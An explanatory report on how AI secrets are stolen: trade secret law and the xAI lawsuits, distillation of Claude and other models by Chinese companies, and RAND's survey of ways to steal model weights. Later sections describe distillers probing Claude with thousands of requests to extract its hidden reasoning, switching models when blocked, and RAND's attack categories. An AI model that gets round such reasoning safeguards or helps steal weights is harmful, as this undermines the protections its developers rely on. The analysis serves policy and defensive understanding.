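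Prosecutors then choose among the incidents they hear about. The first Trump administration ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage, whose cases against academics of Chinese origin mostly failed. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 but continued to pursue Chinese espionage and heavily publicized Ding's arrest. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. An employee who takes files to an American competitor may face only a lawsuit from the old employer. The nationalities of the people prosecuted are therefore a poor guide to who steals AI secrets.

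Some prosecutions also end without settling what happened. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and cannot bring the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The case would be included in a count of espionage cases based on charges but not in one based on convictions.

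No one can calculate a rate of theft from this record. Assuming for illustration that both prosecutions reflect real thefts, the total would be about four if one theft in two becomes public, and about 100 if one in 50 does. Ding's case suggests that detection can depend heavily on luck, but one case isn't enough to tell which total is closer.

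## When does hiring from a rival become theft?

In the United States, a company may hire a rival's researchers and benefit from their skills. It breaks the law if it also obtains or uses the rival's secrets and knows, or has good reason to know, that it has no right to them. That knowledge is hard to prove. When xAI sued OpenAI over engineers who had changed companies, a judge dismissed the case twice because xAI's allegations were mostly about the engineers' conduct and included very little about OpenAI's own.

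### What the owner has to prove

The U.S. *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* gave trade secret owners a right to sue in federal court. An owner has to prove that the information is a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a valuable secret qualifies as a trade secret only if the owner took "reasonable measures" to protect it. The measures don't have to be perfect, since otherwise no stolen secret would qualify. As an example of what companies present to a court, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) lists background checks, security training, encrypted laptops, a dedicated security team, a secrecy agreement that every employee signs, and a certificate that departing employees sign to confirm they have returned everything.

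According to the same document, trade secrets protect "nearly all" of xAI's developments. A claim this broad can backfire, because many courts expect the owner to identify each secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says that model weights and unpublished training methods easily qualify as trade secrets.

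Misappropriation can mean acquiring a secret, disclosing it or using it. An engineer who copies files in breach of a duty of secrecy has already acquired them improperly. The new employer is liable if it acquires a secret that it knows or should know was obtained improperly, or uses one that it knows or should know came from someone who owed the owner secrecy. Persuading someone to break that duty is also an improper way to acquire a secret.

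An owner who wins can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, so damages of $10 million could become $30 million. An owner who sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's lawyers.

A court can order a person not to use or disclose a secret, but it cannot stop them from taking a job. Any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

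### When it is also a crime

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 uses the same definition of a trade secret and creates two offences, which differ mainly in whom the thief meant to benefit. The table gives the maximum penalties for each count. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) notes that attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximums as completed thefts.

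| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent working for one |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | Not required |
| Prison | 10 years | 15 years |
| Fine for a person | Usually $250,000 | $5 million |
| Fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

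For either offence, a court can set a higher fine of up to twice the gain or loss. Prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, while a company that sues only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. That is one reason an employee can lose a civil suit over conduct that never leads to a criminal charge.

### California and London

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so a researcher can usually leave one of them on a Friday and start at another on Monday.

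Companies there rely on secrecy agreements instead. xAI's agreement binds employees "during and after" their employment and requires them to delete company information from their own devices, but it doesn't restrict where they work next.

Some American states let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. A California appeals court rejected this argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), reasoning that it would turn a secrecy agreement into a non-compete, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. An employer in California therefore needs evidence of what the former employee took or used.

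Google DeepMind can do more in Britain, where courts enforce non-competes that are no broader than is reasonable to protect the business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its staff there had non-competes of six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and that Google kept paying them during that time. Google's main advantage is that it doesn't have to prove what a researcher copied or remembers. A researcher who has been away for a year still remembers the experiments, but many of the settings will be out of date, and rivals may have found the same methods themselves.

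A year-long noncompete clause keeps a researcher out of a field that changes every few months. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape these clauses.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on training Grok. In the summer of 2025, xAI arranged for him to sell about $7 million of his shares, partly to keep him at the company. xAI alleges that on July 25, the day he received the last of the money, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. It says he renamed and compressed the files first and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on July 28.

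On August 1, Li signed the certificate saying he had returned everything. Ten days later, xAI found the copying in a routine review of logs from its security software. This was 17 days after the alleged upload, whereas Google took more than 19 months to learn the extent of Linwei Ding's copying. According to xAI, Li admitted in a handwritten statement, and at two meetings with his criminal defense lawyer present, that he had taken the files. xAI says he then agreed to let its investigators search his accounts but did not give them the password for the most important one. His lawyer said Li did not remember it.

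xAI sued on August 28 for trade secret theft, breach of contract, fraud and unlawful access to computer data. It said competitors could save billions of dollars with what Li had taken, but no court has tested that figure.

Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order barred Li from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

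The FBI was investigating Li in February 2026. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, described his dilemma in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*. Prosecutors could use any answers he gives to xAI's questions, but if he stays silent, xAI can ask the civil court to draw conclusions from his silence. Reports of the OpenAI ruling in June mention neither criminal charges against Li nor a verdict in xAI's suit.

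### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession. xAI accused Li and a second engineer of copying source code, and a finance executive of taking plans for data centres. It also said that an OpenAI recruiter had talked to both engineers on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that they had downloaded material while negotiating their job offers.

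OpenAI replied that it had never received any of the files. It said the second engineer had deleted his copies before he started, and that a suspicious-looking link from the recruiter led to a packet about employee benefits. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case or at least strike some allegations, including those about former xAI staff whom xAI had not accused of taking anything.

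The two companies disagree about when Li was offered the job and when he accepted it. xAI says he had accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned on July 28, while OpenAI says it made the offer that day and he accepted by August 1. If OpenAI's dates are right, the alleged copying came three days before the formal offer. That would make it harder to argue that OpenAI offered him the job in exchange for the files, though it wouldn't rule out earlier encouragement.

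A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would support the claim. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the facts in xAI's complaint did not support its claim against OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). She added that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026).

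xAI could have connected OpenAI to the alleged theft in several ways. It could have shown that a recruiter told the engineers to bring files, that OpenAI made a job conditional on them, or that the files ended up in OpenAI's systems. An employer can also be responsible for what its staff do as part of their work. But Li never started at OpenAI, so he couldn't have used anything there. As Tishler points out, the order that protected xAI's files also weakened its case against OpenAI.

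Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI asked for six months to investigate and that Lin refused, saying it should have done so before suing. In its new complaint, xAI argued that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets by asking him to discuss his work at xAI.

On June 15 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. She wrote in the order, quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), that asking candidates about their work is "a routine part of the hiring process" and doesn't by itself suggest that the employer wanted anything confidential. Otherwise employers could face a lawsuit whenever they asked about past work, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*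 (2026) reports.

Lin also found that the complaint described, at most, the passive receipt of information (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). Other companies would be taking a risk if they relied on this too heavily, because under the statute, a company that acquires a secret it knows to be stolen has misappropriated it, even if it didn't ask for the secret. The finding presumably depends on how little xAI could say about what OpenAI knew.

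On July 13 xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and hours later OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees. No decision on the fees has been reported. In its opening brief in August, xAI argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and provided a "roadmap for bad actors", according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has not yet ruled. Apple also sued OpenAI over trade secrets, four days before the fee request, and no ruling in that case has been reported.

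### How anyone could prove use

xAI's complaint about the high bar has some force. The best evidence that OpenAI had used xAI's code would be inside OpenAI, and xAI could not demand to see it without first getting past the motion to dismiss.

Trade secret owners in other industries have made their case with evidence visible from outside the rival company. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and a former head of hardware of using its source code at a new company, AllRide. WeRide's expert said AllRide could not have developed the driving skills it demonstrated ten weeks after one of the men left. AllRide had also put its radar on the front centre of the roof, where WeRide's code required it, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The judge found this evidence enough for a preliminary injunction.

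The same argument would be harder to make about a chatbot. Frontier companies release better models every few months, and by one second-hand account Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method in about two weeks without stealing anything. If that is possible, a sudden improvement is poor evidence of theft. Identical mistakes in two companies' code would be much better evidence, because independent engineers rarely make the same odd mistake. But users of a chatbot can't see its code, and even its developers often can't explain which part of the training produced a particular ability.

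### Three employees who change jobs

Suppose three people leave one AI company for another in California, and all of them have signed secrecy agreements.

Suppose Ruth copies 200 files of training code to her own drive the night before she resigns. If the code is secret and valuable, she has misappropriated it and broken her contract, whether or not she uses it. To convict her, prosecutors would also have to prove that she meant to benefit someone other than her employer and knew the theft would harm it. Her new employer is safe if it doesn't know about the files and receives none of them. But if her new manager sees the old company's name at the top of a file and tells her to carry on, the new employer could also be liable.

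Her case would be less clear if her laptop had backed up the files automatically, because she might have been allowed to make the copies and not known she still had them. Using them later would still be unlawful, and keeping them after signing a certificate that she had none might be too.

Pavel takes no files, but he remembers that a promising training method worked on small models but failed in a large run that cost $20 million. That result can be a trade secret even though he has it only in his head, because rivals would have to spend heavily to discover it. If he describes the failed run to his new colleagues, he has probably disclosed a secret, and they may be liable if they realise where it came from.

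It is much less clear what Pavel should do when a colleague proposes the same method. He can't forget the result, and the court can't bar him from the job for knowing it. If he votes against the idea without giving a reason, he is arguably still using the secret, but his old employer would have nothing to find because the experiment would never be run. He could leave the room, but he couldn't do his job well if he left every discussion of familiar methods. No ruling in xAI's cases settles this.

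Joan is good at designing experiments, a general skill she can use anywhere. She should keep quiet about the unpublished numbers from her old company's tests, but it isn't always easy to separate her judgement from those numbers. Someone who has seen 50 runs fail at high learning rates will start with a low one, and may not remember why.

Interviews raise a similar problem. Under Lin's ruling, Joan's interviewer can ask what she worked on. Lin left open whether a court could rule differently when there is more than a general question, and asking for the exact batch size of an unreleased model could well meet that description.

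### Is it good that researchers can move so easily?

The freedom to change jobs protects workers who have done nothing wrong. A researcher who can leave has a better chance of higher pay, a different research project or a better manager. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because engineers spread useful knowledge when they moved between companies.

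Non-competes also seem to affect specialists in particular. Matt Marx and colleagues found that inventors in Michigan changed jobs less often after the state began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. The effect was greater for those in narrow technical fields, which would include most people who train frontier models. But the study didn't test whether companies kept their secrets better.

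Lawsuits can discourage people from changing employers even where non-competes are void. OpenAI accuses xAI of suing to discourage such moves, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and xAI had evidence that Li had copied files. But an xAI engineer who read about the case might hesitate before answering an OpenAI recruiter.

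Companies have strong financial reasons to hire people for what they know. On the older estimate of how fast methods improve, a year's worth of newer methods could save a follower about $1.8 billion on a single large training run. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. A follower could pay that much and still profit if the new researcher brought only a tenth of the saving, about $180 million. Some of what the researcher brings will be lawful skill and some may be the old employer's secrets, and the company can profit without knowing how much of each it is getting.

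Li's case suggests that California's approach can work against copied files. xAI found the alleged upload in its logs within weeks, and a judge quickly restricted what Li could do next. The approach offers much less protection against employees using what they remember, which a paid non-compete like DeepMind's would at least delay. But a one-year non-compete at xAI would have delayed all eight people who left for OpenAI, and Beck Reed Riden describes specific accusations of taking material against only three of them.

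## How much can a rival copy by questioning a released model?

A rival can copy much of a released model's skill at tasks such as mathematics and coding by training on its answers, but it doesn't get the weights or the methods that produced them. This technique, distillation, is cheap and needs no intrusion, because the model's owner sells the answers. Anthropic attributes more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies. US agencies call distillation the core of those companies' strategy, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. The agencies' list of models they say DeepSeek copied also includes several released too late to fit the agencies' own dates.

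### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to write better code. Its engineers collect programming problems that the model often gets wrong, preferably ones with automatic tests. They send the problems to a stronger model, the teacher, and save its answers along with any reasoning it shows. Then they run the tests, throw out wrong answers and near-duplicates, and train their own model, the student, on the rest.

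That last step works like pre-training, except that the text comes from the teacher. For a problem $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the software adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's text. An outsider usually gets only that text, while a company that distils its own model can also use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the selected token alone.

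A student model learns more from a teacher model's written-out reasoning than from its answer alone. If the teacher replies "42", the student learns one number, but a worked solution also gives it the steps. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, which is the industry body for the largest AI companies, calls these steps a prime target.

A student can also learn from the teacher's scores, without copying its sentences. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

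A rival can do all of this without breaking into a computer, but a distiller in China may have to lie to get an account, since Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude there.

### What the student learns and what it misses

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* how little data can be enough. They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model, then selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly written. Training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on this selection took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16, and training on 1,000 random ones gave 11. The test is too small for the difference between 15 and 16 to mean anything, but the results suggest that careful filtering can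 replace a lot of data.

A thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics from scratch. Qwen had presumably learned most of what it needed in pre-training, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. Distillation therefore works best for a company that already has a good base model.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compares copying with learning by trial and error. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by R1, and the trained model solved 72.6% of the same competition's problems. A model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%. The copy came fairly close to R1, which is about 20 times larger and scored 79.8%. However, DeepSeek was copying its own model, not a rival's. Its researchers cautioned that going beyond the existing frontier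 may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples barely covered. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge. Today's distillers should do better because they use far better base models and check answers automatically, but their models can still look stronger than they are. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios was careful to say in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

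Safety measures transfer badly. Thousands of coding answers contain few refusals for a student model to learn from, and they don't include the filters that the original company runs around its model. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is probably because general reasoning improves along with coding. Anthropic gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

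A model's answers reveal even less of its developers' research know-how than its weights would, so a rival that trains on those answers has to collect new ones whenever the model improves.

### What Anthropic says it found

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account. The company said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had linked each campaign to a specific laboratory through internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

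The three campaigns differed in size and purpose. MiniMax accounted for around four-fifths of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1%. It had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers for reinforcement learning. It also asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

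In September, Anthropic accused four more companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The periods in the table vary, so the September figures can't be used to rank the companies by total use of Claude.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
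| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

Not all these exchanges became training examples. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used most of its traffic during one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to develop software for its own research. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries.

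All of these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused, supports export controls against China, and has published no logs that would let an outsider check the counts. But Anthropic can observe its own traffic well, and some of the accused asked Claude to write the software that handled the copied answers. Its claims about who sent the requests are therefore easier to believe than its claims about how much the resulting models improved.

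DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, telling the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It said V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added such text. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the newer allegations, because R1 and V3 finished training more than a year before the July 2026 traffic.

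### Do the dates in the US advisory fit?

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published their own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

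The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, so most of the twelve came too late to be used for either release. DeepSeek later updated both models, which explains some of the mismatch.

| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek release it could plausibly have helped |
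|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | V3 update, March 24, 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 28, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 5 and 7, 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 29, 2025 |
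| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 1, 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI product. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

The claim about R1 fails even if later updates count, because the last one came on May 28, 2025, six days after Claude Sonnet 4 was released and before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 were. The claim about V3 works only if "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2 and "mid-2025" extends into the autumn. The agencies may have combined several years of activity under DeepSeek's two best-known model names, which would be careless but wouldn't mean the distillation never happened.

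The list also does little to explain how the original R1 learned to reason. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on it that certainly came out before R1, and neither was built to reason at length. OpenAI's o1 was, but it isn't on the list.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That amount covers only the final training of the original V3, before most of the listed models existed, and DeepSeek's technical report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people misread it as the whole cost of the model, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own.

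Two smaller details are also odd. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. The agencies also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic said in the same month that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable that it describes is Z.ai's.

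### Core or supplement?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. That evidence shows that the companies wanted the data badly, but not how much worse their models would be without it.

Size alone gives different answers for different stages of training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If a company harvested 10 billion tokens, that would be

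$$\frac{10 \times 10^{9}}{14.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.07\%$$

of such a dataset. Post-training uses far less text. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about 16 times as many as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to turn ordinary Qwen models into strong reasoners. So distillation could supply a large part of a company's post-training data while contributing almost nothing to pre-training.

Better evidence would come from comparing two models trained the same way, one with the harvested answers and one without. Only the accused companies could run that comparison, and they have little reason to publish it. Internal training records would also help, but the advisory contains neither these records nor such a comparison.

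The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic's reports. It repeats the detail about MiniMax switching models within 24 hours, and Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish. The public evidence makes it reasonable to believe that several Chinese companies use American models heavily in post-training. But it doesn't support calling distillation the core of all six companies' work, particularly since they also pre-train their own base models, and at least MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on their own experiments.

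New defences at Anthropic may offer a test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation. The company says they have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90% to 99%. If other American companies manage the same, and distillation is the main way Chinese companies keep up, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. Export controls could also widen the gap, so researchers would have to separate the two effects.

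### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

The clearest legal claim against distillation without permission is breach of contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic says the campaigns also broke its regional restrictions. But a contract claim is difficult to pursue against a company in China, because the company's name may not appear on any of the accounts and an American court's judgment is hard to enforce there. The claim against SenseTime is weaker still, since a company that buys transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

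Copyright gives AI companies less protection against this copying. American copyright law protects only works by human authors, so an answer that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright owner. AI companies' terms also commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the output.

Trade secret law might cover some of this copying. An answer that any subscriber can get is not secret. A company that hides its model's reasoning has a better argument that the reasoning is secret, and opening accounts under false names may count as an improper means of getting it. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes could be misappropriation of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. An AI company could argue that the same applies to collecting millions of answers, though the comparison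 is inexact because the quotes came from an existing secret database, whereas a model writes each answer on request.

Some of the methods Anthropic describes, such as paying with stolen cards or using stolen login credentials, are crimes regardless of whether distillation is legal. KEYT reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions. But a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to act on.

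American companies don't agree among themselves either. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection, and to address the latter with narrow legal and commercial measures. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta says it used distillation throughout the training of its Muse Glimmer model, so both have an interest in distillation remaining accepted. Earlier, when Anthropic made its first accusations, Fortune (2026) had asked where industry-standard practice begins.

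Many people also see hypocrisy in the complaint, since American companies trained their models on books, articles and code without asking the people who wrote them. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors have a stronger copyright complaint than Anthropic does, because copyright protects their books and probably doesn't protect Claude's answers. But Anthropic can also complain that its customers agreed not to build rival models and that the alleged distillers used false identities, which makes its case stronger in that respect. A company that defends training on other people's books as a form of learning has a weak basis for calling training on its own model's answers theft, so its better complaint is about the alleged fraud.

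### What the defences cost honest users

A company can look for accounts that behave like distillers. These accounts send huge numbers of similar requests, concentrate on a few valuable skills, and often reach their usage limits as soon as they are opened. A start-up launching a busy product or a researcher running a large benchmark can look much the same.

Even an accurate detector will flag many of these honest users, because they greatly outnumber the distillers. Suppose a company has 2 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers. A detector that finds 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 18,000 distillers and 19,800 honest customers. Anthropic can ask the owners of suspicious accounts to verify their identity instead of banning them at once. This makes mistakes less harmful, but some honest users still have to hand over identity documents.

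Investigations also affect users' privacy. Anthropic's September report describes messages people typed into Kimi and DeepSeek, including some in which an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and live passwords. These people didn't know their messages were going to Claude and hadn't agreed to let Anthropic's investigators read them.

Hiding the model's reasoning affects legitimate users as well as rivals. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training a student model but also makes it harder for programmers to work out why an agent made a mistake. A safeguard introduced with Fable 5.1 also stops new accounts using Anthropic's API from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that lead up to Claude's reasoning, which some developers have legitimate reasons to do.

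Distillers have found ways around such restrictions before. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests designed to draw out Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a security company also found a flaw that let researchers move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another.

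The reduction of 90% to 99% comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which describes the evidence as early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. The drop is large, but Anthropic can't count extraction it fails to detect. The remaining extraction could still be useful. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and 1% of that would be about 30,000, or 30 times the number of examples Muennighoff and colleagues used in total.

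The agencies' most contentious advice is to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Distillers may train on slightly worse reasoning for weeks, whereas an error message would prompt them to try another account. A customer the company wrongly suspects would also get worse answers, and would have no reason to appeal. SecureWorld notes that heavy users who read the advisory may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a company can do this only if it recognises who they are.

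Researchers have tried to design alterations that hurt only the student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) notes that the best earlier methods were impractical because they also made the teacher considerably worse. Its approach includes having a second model rewrite the reasoning before the customer sees it. Another idea is to change only the few sentences in the reasoning that matter most to the conclusion, since smaller changes are harder to notice.

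The same paper considers watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in a model's answers that would show up in a student model trained on them. A watermark could provide the evidence of use that trade secret owners usually lack, though it doesn't prevent copying. Most existing watermarks raise too many false alarms to be reliable evidence, so an accused company can plausibly deny copying.

Sharing warnings between companies would help because distillers move to whichever model has the weakest protection. According to Anthropic, when Fable's safeguards spoiled Z.ai's attempt to copy its hacking skills, Z.ai switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic already passes technical details to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies want much more sharing, but they haven't said who would organise it or what legal protection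 competitors would have when they share customer data. Sharing could also cause an honest customer to lose access to several companies' models because one company made a mistake.

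## Could an intruder take the model weights, and how well are they protected?

A leading intelligence agency could probably steal a frontier company's model weights if it made the theft a top priority. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concluded that no company could yet stop such an attack, and most of the commitments that companies have published are aimed at weaker attackers. No company has publicly confirmed that an intruder took the weights of a leading closed model. In the intrusions that companies have acknowledged, the intruders got staff discussions, customer records and test code.

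### Ways to reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier companies, and listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into giving away a password |
| Undermining the access control system | Using a back door in the login software |
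| Bypassing security altogether | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded server |
| AI-specific attacks | Planting malicious code in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up the electromagnetic signals that a computer gives off |
| Physical access | Hiding a small device in a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | Breaking into a supplier whose software the company uses |
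| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers also combine methods, and they often start with systems only indirectly connected to their target. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, where attackers exploited a flaw in a media program that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a supplier or an extra copy of the weights.

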